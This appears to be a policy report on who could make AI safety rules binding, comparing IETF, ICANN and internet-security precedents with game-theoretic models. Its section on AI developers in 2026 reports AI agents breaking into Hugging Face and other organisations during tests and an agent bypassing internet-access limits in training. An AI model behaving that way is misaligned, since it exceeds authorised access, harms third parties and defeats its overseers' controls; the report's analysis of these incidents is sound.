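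In Vienna, Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer when they already handled sessions at scale. The question was fair, because the new layer's backers were proposing a session protocol just as MCP's maintainers were removing sessions from MCP, in a version dated five days later. ITmedia's *MCPが最新ロードマップを発表* (2026), a Japanese trade report, explains that sessions had made it hard to spread work across many servers. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the engineers behind agentproto, argued in Vienna that a protocol could offer sessions without this problem, and that MCP's difficulty with it showed that a new protocol was needed.

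The IETF may have more influence through the standards that agent protocols use, such as OAuth. ITmedia reports that MCP's maintainers plan to give agents their own identities and permissions, and to work with IETF groups including the one responsible for OAuth. Meta and the software firm Sierra are developing a protocol for agents that deal with businesses on a customer's behalf, with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. This protocol also uses OAuth, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. Customers will decide whether an agent can only read their account or also change it, and businesses will limit what it can do. If the IETF improves how OAuth handles delegation, the improvements could reach agents whose makers never attend an IETF meeting.

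The US government has so far taken a similar approach. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research, and NIST asked for comments on agent security and on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary published by Mondaq, says NIST will produce voluntary guidelines and expects to coordinate rather than mandate, so it overstates the initiative's force when it also claims that the risks of agents become "a regulatory compliance obligation". NIST says it worries that people will be slow to adopt agents they can't rely on or connect to other systems. Companies that sell agents share that worry, so they have reason to help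 write such standards and use them, but less reason to accept a rule that would keep a profitable but dangerous model off the market.

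## The view that binding AI safety rules need public authority

Those who hold the third view think that a private body can't impose a costly safety rule without government backing. Some would let companies, engineers and civil society groups draft the rules and have governments enforce them. Others want governments to make the rules too, by treaty or through a new international agency.

Both camps rely on roughly the same argument, though they rarely set it out in full:

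1. An unsafe AI model can harm people who neither built it nor bought it.
2. A company can leave a voluntary scheme, or never join, if protecting those people costs it too much.
3. Only a state can compel a company that never agreed to a rule.
4. So a safety rule will reliably bind an unwilling developer only if a state backs it.

Few people dispute the first premise. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biological agent designed with AI in one country and released in another.

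Mueller and Yoo also accept that premise. But they deny that the second premise matters much in practice, because they expect outside pressure, much of it legal, to keep firms from leaving.

People who want the internet bodies to govern only connections can reject the third premise for connections, because a service can refuse to connect to an agent even if the agent's operator never agreed to the rule.

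The third premise is too strong, since browser makers pressed website operators to adopt HTTPS without seeking their agreement. The premise holds for AI only if no private company has similar power over developers. The argument also leaves open who should write the rules, because a state can enforce rules that someone else drafted.

### Private drafting and public enforcement

In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined G7 leaders at their summit in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter" into separate regimes. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

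Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the companies' offer obviously self-serving, because companies that sell worldwide would rather face one set of rules than many. But it recommends that the G7 accept the offer while bringing governments and civil society into the standards process, putting governments in charge of overseeing it, and making the resulting rules enforceable. Otherwise, Brookings argues, the companies would get the uniform technical standards they want, and governments would appear to be acting without holding anyone to account.

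Brookings also claims that a standard is only a suggestion if compliance is voluntary. That is too sweeping, since IETF standards are voluntary and the internet runs on them. The claim is more plausible for a rule that costs a company money and mostly benefits other people.

For enforcement, Brookings points to two precedents in finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that fall short risk a place on a blacklist that damages their standing in financial markets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. (Brookings dates the committee to after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers founded it in the 1970s.)

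These cases show that a standard can bind firms even when the body that wrote it can't punish them. But they are weaker evidence that governments will enforce what a multi-stakeholder body writes. FATF's standards come from governments, and Basel's from central banks and bank supervisors, so the enforcers had largely agreed to the rules in advance. EU and US laws that already rely on private standards or auditors are closer precedents.

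The Brookings paper also focuses less on dangerous models than its title might suggest. It uses "behavioral standards" to mean rules for how AI companies behave in the market, such as whether they let other developers connect to their systems and buy computing power, with audits to check compliance. A company could follow these rules and still release a model that helps people make nerve agents. The paper's case for enforcement also applies to safety rules, but Brookings doesn't specify what those rules should be or which authority would apply them to AI developers.

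A similar division of labour may be emerging for AI agents. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an arrangement in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments enforce obligations and independent evaluators check compliance. It adds that nobody has settled who will have the power to enforce the rules.

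### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues offer one of the more detailed plans for government-made rules. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would cover civilian AI but not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

Each country would have its own regulator, which would license AI developers and deal with them directly. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and the new organisation would check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. It would also offer to monitor firms for countries that lacked the staff.

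A country that failed certification, for example by letting its developers skip the required safety tests, would lose trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain or depend on its AI, and could stop selling it advanced chips. This would hurt every AI firm in the country, so even the careful ones would have a reason to lobby for proper regulation.

Sanctions often fail because each government would like the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

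Aviation is the model for this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines, but it doesn't ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets the standards and, if not, can ban its airlines from operating in the US. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. Shipping works similarly, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that break the rules.

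Trager and colleagues also cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties have mostly failed to achieve their aims, but that those with a trade component are much more likely to succeed. This supports their choice of penalty, but also suggests that a treaty without a trade component would probably achieve little.

The aviation analogy has a weakness, because an AI model, unlike a plane, can enter a country without landing there. Anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Even if a company keeps its weights private, foreign customers can use the model over the internet. An importing country might also struggle to learn whether a manufacturer had used an uncertified model to design its product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export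 controls would have to evolve. Their scheme would probably work better on companies that want to sell openly in large markets than on anyone willing to use a copied model in secret.

The plan still gives private participants a role. Trager and colleagues want technical experts and civil society on the organisation's board, alongside countries with and without advanced AI industries. They credit ICANN with running parts of the internet effectively and keeping access open, but note that many people, especially in governments that want more influence, criticise it for lacking legitimate oversight. They think private bodies often sacrifice legitimacy for speed.

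### OpenAI's proposals and other agencies

On 13 May 2026, as President Trump arrived in China for talks with Xi Jinping, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a global AI body led by the US with China as a member. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and suggested building it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, with AI safety institutes in other countries, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*

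Altman went further in a July article for the Financial Times, which SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised. His forum would set standards, assess risks and make AI technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He said it could also govern the AI labs and protect against commercial pressure to race ahead unsafely.

Withholding technology could be a powerful penalty for a country or customer that depends on American models, but it would do much less to restrain OpenAI, which supplies the technology. A government would still need some way to punish OpenAI for breaking a rule, and the proposal is vague about how it would do that. The IAEA has a similar gap, since it can report a violation to the UN Security Council but relies on the council's members to act.

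*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, collects 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven models:

- building scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- responding to emergencies
- conducting joint research
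- sharing AI's benefits or access to it

Only the third and fourth models are mainly about enforcing rules. The review classes the certification plan under coordination, though the plan also includes enforcement. Other proposals would give an agency more direct power. Chowdhury's proposal would let a global body order changes to a generative AI model or halt its use. Nindler's would let the Security Council authorise force in extreme cases.

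The review gives ICANN as an example of setting norms. Some of the scholars it cites consider ICANN a success and a good model for AI, but a body can succeed at setting norms without being able to compel developers to obey them.

### Speed and expertise

Governments are slow to agree, and their officials often know less about AI than the companies do. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how long some past agreements took. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, whereas in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut.

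Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations over AI to be particularly hard, because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies hold much of the expertise. They also warn that a central agency gives lobbyists a single target and may fail to adapt as the technology changes. Regular renegotiation and rules that expire could help it adapt.

Supporters of private drafting have a fairly good reply, since their approach uses the companies' expertise and governments only have to enforce the result. Trager and colleagues would start with a small group of willing countries and let national regulators respond to violations. Neither approach makes it easy to agree on the standards themselves, and Trager and colleagues assume that this agreement will come before certification.

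A single government can also compel a leading developer to act at short notice, though perhaps clumsily. In June 2026, after reports that someone had bypassed a safeguard, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The order lends some support to the complaint about expertise, because officials demanded a distinction that the company couldn't make.

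Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, object to a central agency for a different reason. They consider it premature and prefer many overlapping forums, so that the failure of one doesn't bring down the rest. They cite ICANN as proof that stakeholders can organise themselves and make the arrangement last. (Kerry worked on ICANN's current accountability system, first as an official and later as a lawyer.) But they think more policymakers need to be involved in AI because it raises a much broader set of public questions than internet addresses do. They also expect much of the response to AI's risks to come from individual countries. Their objection to centralisation leaves the case for public authority largely intact.

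### American opposition

The US rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence and wouldn't allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). US opposition is a serious problem for any plan that needs American leadership, including OpenAI's.

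The argument for public authority does not require a global agency, because national and state governments can bind the developers in their jurisdictions. California and the EU already impose some duties on developers. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, hopes that laws in California, New York and Illinois will lead to a national standard and then to an international framework under American leadership. The first step is under way, but the last would require the US government to change its position.

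Other countries could instead make access to their markets conditional on accepting safety principles. On 9 November a group of governments and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed an appeal from Paris in which developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Later that month President Macron told a UN summit in Barbados that companies should have to accept the appeal's principles before gaining market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

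Macron's suggestion resembles the trade penalty that Trager and colleagues propose, and it would bring a voluntary promise closer to an enforceable rule. But a country that shut out leading American models would deprive its own businesses of them, and might face retaliation from the United States. The threat would be more credible if the governments of several large markets made it together.

### Whether rivals would join

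China says it wants international cooperation on AI, but it has backed its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The number of signatories has since reached 38, according to a Russian report, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (Klerk.ru, 2026). The report lists sharing technology and aligning national strategies among the organisation's tasks but mentions no enforcement role. China may see little reason to join an American-led body when it already has one at home.

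An agency could attract more members by asking less of them. Cihon and colleagues point out that negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the US could join without a Senate vote. They doubt that a central AI body could have both wide membership and strict rules.

OpenAI responds by citing the IAEA, which the US and the Soviet Union both supported while they built up their nuclear arsenals. The US and China have also made some narrow agreements on AI. They have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to share methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use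 AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of this allows either country to inspect the other's developers, and inspection is the part of the IAEA's work most important to OpenAI's comparison.

Trager and colleagues would proceed without the holdouts and rely on trade to draw them in. This might work on a small country that exports most of what it makes, but it would work less well on China, which has a huge domestic market and a strong interest in making its own chips.

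Private standards bodies may have an advantage here. *International AI Institutions* cites research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. Engineers from both countries might therefore agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and each government could require the test at home without accepting a common regulator. Agreeing on what result should keep a model off the market would be harder, because that depends on how much risk each country will accept.

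## Whether safety standards spread by themselves

According to Mueller and Yoo, market forces rather than state mandates drive most adoption of voluntary standards. This fairly describes the standards that connect computers. Whether it holds for safety standards depends on how much of a precaution's benefit goes to the company that pays for it. Two simple games with made-up numbers show why.

### An interoperability game and a safety game

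Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to use a common message format for their agents. Adopting it costs a company 2, because its engineers have to rewrite some software. It brings the company 10 if its rival adopts the format too, and nothing otherwise. Each company's payoffs are:

| | Rival adopts | Rival doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | 8 | −2 |
| Company doesn't adopt | 0 | 0 |

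If both companies have adopted the format, neither gains by leaving, since it would give up 8 and get 0, so the standard needs no enforcement. But neither gains by adopting first, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. A company that thinks its rival will adopt with probability *p* can expect 10*p* − 2 from adopting, which is positive when *p* is above 20 per cent.

Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025, four months after its rival Anthropic released it. Other companies then had good reason to expect MCP to last.

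Now suppose a standard requires companies to test their models for longer before releasing them. Complying costs a company 6 and benefits both companies by 4 each, perhaps because an accident at either one would scare away customers from both. If both comply, each gets 4 from its own testing and 4 from its rival's, minus the cost of 6:

| | Rival complies | Rival doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 2 | −2 |
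| Company doesn't comply | 4 | 0 |

A company's payoff is 2 higher if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does. So both companies skip them and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had complied. Harré used this prisoner's dilemma to explain why penalties matter.

These payoffs don't include effects on the public. If the tests also prevented 100 units of harm to people who deal with neither company, the tests would be far more valuable, but the companies' calculations would be the same. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality.

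### When a penalty is large enough

Suppose someone detects a breach with probability *q* and imposes a penalty of *F*. A company that skips the tests then expects to lose *qF*. If its rival complies, it gets 2 for complying and 4 − *qF* for not complying. If its rival doesn't comply, it gets −2 for complying and −*qF* for not complying. In both cases, complying is at least as good as not complying when:

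*qF* ≥ 2

A penalty of 4 is enough if inspectors catch at least half of all breaches, and a penalty of 20 is enough if they catch a tenth.

The two games can also be combined. Suppose a company that breaks the safety rule loses the 8 it gains from the common message format. The condition becomes 8*q* ≥ 2, so a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough. This would appeal to anyone who wants internet bodies to enforce safety rules, because fairly poor inspection could work if the penalty were disconnection.

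The threat of cutting a company off depends on the company losing the whole 8. If only some of its partners cut it off and it loses 2, detection has to be certain for the threat to work. If there are only two companies, the one that cuts off its rival also loses 8, so its threat isn't very credible. The threat is more credible from a gatekeeper that has plenty of other companies to deal with. The IETF can't make such a threat, since it publishes its standards for anyone to use.

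Making compliance cheaper is an alternative to punishing companies. A company gains 4 in benefits from its own testing, so it will comply without a penalty if the cost falls from 6 to below 4.

Internet security offers a test of this reasoning, because some security standards mainly benefit those who adopt them, while others mainly benefit strangers.

### HTTPS

A website that adopts HTTPS protects its own visitors, even if no other website adopts it. Let's Encrypt reduced the cost of adoption, and browser warnings penalized sites that didn't adopt it. Browsers almost always detected those sites, because they check every page they load. Browser makers have also imposed a harsher penalty on companies that issue certificates improperly, by no longer trusting them. The US mandate added legal pressure, but only on federal sites.

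Adoption rose quickly after these changes. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS accounted for 30 to 45 per cent of page visits in Google's Chrome browser in 2015, and 95 to 99 per cent by about 2020. They work on Chrome's security team. Their figures count visits rather than websites, so popular sites weigh more heavily.

Let's Encrypt's parent organisation, ISRG, gives lower figures, using data from the Firefox browser. The worldwide share rose from below 30 per cent to around 80 per cent in about five years and has stayed there, while the American share is close to 95 per cent (ISRG, 2025). ISRG's director puts the starting point at 39 per cent in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), but the growth is large on either figure.

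Much of the traffic that is still unencrypted is probably harmless. Mozilla's *https first in firefox 136* (2025) reports that Firefox could not move 7.9 per cent of page loads to HTTPS. Pages on local networks, such as a home router's settings page, can't easily get certificates, and they made up 5.5 percentage points of this. The remaining 2.4 points were insecure visits to other pages.

Even so, the last few per cent of visits without HTTPS have hardly fallen since 2020. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and found that, for many, switching wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Google therefore planned a stronger penalty. From October 2026, Chrome would by default ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw less than one such warning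 a week.

Most websites adopted HTTPS without being legally required to, which is encouraging for those who favour voluntary standards. But HTTPS mainly benefited the websites' own customers.

### DNSSEC

Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to domain name records. Without them, an attacker who forges a record can send visitors to the wrong machine. This works only if the domain's owner signs its records and the service that looks up the address checks the signatures, so each side has little reason to start if the other hasn't.

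This is close to the interoperability game, but the players are stuck at the outcome where nobody adopts. Bucknall and colleagues say that DNSSEC dates from 2005 and still has single-digit adoption, partly because of this collective action problem. Their figure comes from the DNSSEC-Tools project's statistics site and doesn't separate signing domains from checking signatures, so it is only a rough guide. DNSSEC's slow adoption suggests that even a standard that would benefit all its users may fail to spread if the old system works well enough without it.

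### Signing and checking routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. The protocol can't check whether an announcement is true, so a network can attract traffic meant for another, by mistake or on purpose.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets networks check announcements in two steps:

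1. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record that names the network allowed to announce it. The record can also limit how small a part of the block that network may announce separately.
2. Other networks compare the announcements they receive with these records. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if records cover the addresses but none matches, and unknown if no record covers them. Each network decides for itself whether to reject invalid announcements.

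Signing address records mostly protects the signer. Rejecting invalid routes protects a network's own customers from misdirection, but it also protects the address holder and other networks further along. However, *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that many invalid announcements come from poor record-keeping rather than attacks, so a network that rejects one may stop its customers from reaching a legitimate website. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that North Korea once cut itself off from the internet with a mistake in its own signed record.

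Signing is well ahead of filtering, as the incentives would suggest. In February 2026, 60.3 per cent of routes using the older and more common type of internet address (IPv4) were valid, but filtering protected only 26.6 per cent of the vantage points tested, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific. APNIC says signing is low-risk and has clear benefits, while operators put off filtering because they worry about dropping legitimate traffic. By 29 June, signed records covered 67.43 per cent of announced address blocks, according to Hurricane Electric data in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

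The 26.6 per cent figure may understate the effect of filtering, because a large network that filters also shields smaller ones that get their routes from it. Kentik, which monitors network traffic, finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. Tian and colleagues traced the paths of test packets from 1,811 networks between April and July 2026, using only IPv6, the newer type of address. Fewer than 10 per cent of the traces led only towards the invalid source when a legitimate alternative existed, compared with about a quarter when there was none.

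Some of the fastest growth came from central organisations rather than thousands of separate decisions. Between April and July 2026, China's signing coverage rose from 4 to 81 per cent because its national registry published records for the country's main internet providers. One record grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975. Indonesia's coverage rose from 66 to 90 per cent in three months, according to APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025).

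Indonesia's registry and an internet exchange point, a place where networks connect to swap traffic, together enforced a policy of dropping invalid routes, according to MANRS's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026). This is a small example of a gatekeeper making a voluntary standard binding. But when APNIC reported in March, only a little over 22 per cent of Indonesia's vantage points were protected by filtering.

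### Forged source addresses

Every data packet carries its sender's address, but the sender can substitute someone else's. Attackers use forged addresses to hide where an attack comes from and to direct floods of unwanted traffic at a victim. Since 2000, an IETF document, Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38), has advised networks to drop outgoing packets whose source addresses don't belong to the network they come from.

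BCP 38 is the closest of the four to the safety game. A network that follows it stops its own users from attacking others with forged packets, but can still receive forged packets from everywhere else. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, call this a problem of misaligned incentives, because the benefit goes to other people's networks and their customers. (The same is largely true of obeying robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated crawlers to stay away.)

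Luckie and colleagues measured compliance through the Spoofer project, in which volunteers run a program that sends forged packets from their computers to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the volunteer's network isn't filtering them. The Internet Society (2013) reported the project's 2013 estimate that about 25 per cent of networks allowed forged packets out. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested still did. Luckie and colleagues found no measurable rise in filtering over a decade.

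The volunteers weren't a random sample, and by 2019 they had tested only about a tenth of the world's networks. More recent evidence is indirect but doesn't suggest much progress. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found that a growing number of networks were passing on packets with source addresses reserved for private use, which should never appear on the public internet. That shows poor filtering where networks meet, but not how many networks would let a customer forge an ordinary address.

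Persuasion had little effect. The Spoofer project sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed its test, then stopped in December 2018. Networks kept fixing the problem at the same rate, so Luckie and colleagues concluded that the emails had made no measurable difference. From April 2018 the project also named networks on public mailing lists, and CAIDA, the research centre that runs the project, still does. The *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) lists no fixes inferred from that month's American and Canadian tests, and the *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists six. One of the six networks had first failed the test in 2016.

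Pledges did no better. In 2014 the Internet Society helped launch MANRS, an initiative whose members publicly commit to good routing practices, including filtering forged packets. Luckie and colleagues found that members were no more likely than other networks to do this filtering. They think the remaining networks will probably comply only if equipment makers turn filtering on by default.

China Telecom is a more hopeful example of a MANRS pledge. It joined in late 2020 after misdirecting other networks' traffic in several major incidents, and according to Kentik, no Chinese telecoms company has caused a major one since. But those incidents were public and had damaged the company's reputation, whereas forged packets are much harder to trace.

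The contrast between route signing and BCP 38 supports the safety game fairly well, because network operators are responsible for both. They adopted route signing, which protects their own addresses, but neglected BCP 38, which protects strangers. The difference in incentives may not explain all of this, since breaches of BCP 38 are also harder to detect. In the game's terms, both *q* and *F* are low for BCP 38.

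### What AI developers did in 2026

AI developers' behavior has provided evidence both for and against the safety game. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced its safety policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the game, in which a company that pauses while its rival carries on gets −2, but a company with a long lead can pause and still be ahead when it resumes.

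OpenAI's behaviour later in the year is harder to reconcile with the game. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

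In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI responded with a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

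Anthropic also showed some restraint. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control its pace and committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026).

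AI companies do sometimes pause when their rivals might not. But each company that paused did so after incidents involving its own models and decided for itself when to resume, rather than following a common safety standard. Restraint may also be less common than it looks, because outsiders hear about the pauses that companies announce but seldom about those they considered and rejected.

### Why they held back

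The companies may have been protecting themselves. An agent that ignores its limits could damage its developer's own systems, and customers won't want to buy it. If testing were worth 7 rather than 4 to the company that did it, that company would test, at a cost of 6, whatever its rival did. Self-protection probably explains much of the decision to shelve the release, since a model that exceeds its authority is defective as well as dangerous.

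However, self-protection only motivates companies up to a point. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, while an accident with a very capable model could harm the public far more. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore take too little care over the worst risks. It also has little reason to prevent harm that nobody will trace back to it.

Liability may also have mattered. The Hugging Face attack had an identifiable victim and an identifiable developer, which makes a legal claim much easier than in, say, a fraud committed with an anonymous copy of a model. The attack also embarrassed the developer, which sells agents to businesses, so a visible pause could help repair its reputation.

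The effect of expected regulation is harder to assess. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several AI companies. But President Trump had publicly rejected new guardrails by mid-September, so the companies had mixed signals about whether binding rules were coming. OpenAI's first pause also came before the Senate investigation. The incidents, the bad publicity and the investigations all fell within about three months, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

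Another possible explanation for the matched pledges is that the companies expect to face each other many times. Suppose they play the safety game repeatedly, and each complies until the other stops, then never complies again. A company that breaks the rule gains 2 in that round but loses 2 in every later round. If the companies value all rounds equally, complying is worthwhile when each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. One company's promise to match another's is a step towards this kind of bargain.

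The bargain would be fragile because it depends on each company being able to see what the other does, and it gets harder to maintain as more companies join the race. A few days after Amodei's proposal, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company also has little reason to care about later rounds if it believes that the first to build a much more powerful model will win the whole market.

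Amodei's proposal fits this account. He called for evaluators inside companies, industry coordination and global cooperation, but Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, which would burden it much less than slowing down alone. Evaluators would raise *q*, the chance of detecting a breach, and could show whether a company keeps its other promises. The networks in MANRS apparently lacked such a check for forged packets. Evaluators would not raise *F* unless someone was willing to act on what they found.

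## Who could cut off a developer that breaks the rules

If outside evaluators found that a developer had broken a safety rule, someone would still have to penalise the developer. On the internet, private organisations sometimes do this by withholding something the offender needs. ICANN can put a seller of domain names out of business, and browser makers can do the same to a company that issues website certificates. Whether anyone could treat an AI developer this way depends on what the developer needs and who controls it.

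### ICANN's chain of contracts

ICANN's power begins with the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain and the servers holding its records. When someone visits a .com address, the service that looks up the address uses this file to find the .com servers, which direct it towards the website. If ICANN had .com removed from the file, most people would soon be unable to reach any .com address.

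The rest of ICANN's power comes from contracts:

1. The company that runs a top-level domain, known as a registry, signs an agreement with ICANN. Verisign does this for .com.
2. Registrars, which sell names to the public, sign a separate agreement. It allows them to enter names in the registries' databases, as an older version of ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* puts it.
3. Each registrar must have a contract with everyone who registers a name through it. According to ICANN's *Registrant Rights and Remedies* (2026), customers must have access to the registrar's prices and its terms for suspending a name.

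ICANN has no contract with a registrar's customers, so to stop a fraudster it has to put pressure on the registrar. If a registrar suspends a customer's name unfairly, ICANN can check that the registrar disclosed its terms, but can't make it lift the suspension.

Country-code domains such as .uk and .ru are largely outside this system. Most of their operators haven't signed the standard registry agreement, and ICANN rejects complaints about names in those domains.

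ICANN first sends private inquiries to a registrar that breaks its agreement. If these fail, ICANN publishes a formal notice under its *Formal Resolution Process* (2017), with a history of the case. The registrar then has a short period, often 21 days, to fix the problem. If it doesn't, ICANN can terminate the agreement. For serious breaches, ICANN can also stop the registrar from registering new names for up to 12 months.

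### The 2024 rules on abuse

Before 2024, registrars had to investigate reports of abuse, but their contracts did not clearly require them to stop it. ICANN negotiated amendments with the industry. Registries approved them with 80 per cent in favour and registrars with 94 per cent, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the GAC, the committee of governments that advises ICANN.

Since 5 April 2024, registrars have had to act promptly to stop or disrupt "DNS abuse" when they have good evidence that someone is using one of their domains for it. ICANN's *New Report* (2024) limits the term to malware, phishing, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (redirecting people to fake websites) and spam that delivers any of these.

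This is an encouraging precedent for voluntary governance, because an industry voted to accept a duty that costs it money and mostly protects other people. Governments had been pressing for it, and registrars that already dealt with abuse probably wanted their less careful competitors to bear the same costs. But the companies were voting on changes to contracts they already needed, and AI developers have no such contract with a standards body.

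ICANN's handling of Trustname, an Estonian registrar, shows how it enforces its rules. Murphy (2026) reports that Trustname advertised itself as "bulletproof" and said it would act against a domain only if it received court orders from three countries. ICANN found that Trustname had been dismissing abuse reports without investigating them, and in February 2026 the registrar put an improvement plan in place.

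The violations continued, according to ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026). In one case, Trustname confirmed that a customer was using a domain to spread malware but did not promptly suspend it. Trustname warned the customer that it might suspend the domain within three business days and advised him to be "fully ready for domain migration". It rejected other reports because the sender used a free email service.

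ICANN sent this notice on 10 June and gave Trustname 21 days to comply. Three more notices followed, the last on 26 August. ICANN terminated the agreement the next day, partly under a clause that covers three serious breaches within a year, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*. The termination took effect on 11 September. ICANN said it would move Trustname's domains to other registrars so that honest customers could keep their names.

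ICANN's penalty was severe, but it came almost seven months after the February plan, and a phishing site can do its damage in a day. The median share of Trustname's domains reported for phishing rose from about 0.7 per cent in January to about 10 per cent in August. Trustname was also small, with fewer than 1,500 domains at the last count, and removing a registrar with millions of customers would be much harder.

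### What the figures show

In the first six months of the new rules, ICANN opened 192 investigations, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains. After two years, it had opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480, and these had helped to stop abuse involving over 25,000 domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). NiceNIC is a registrar summarising ICANN's figures.

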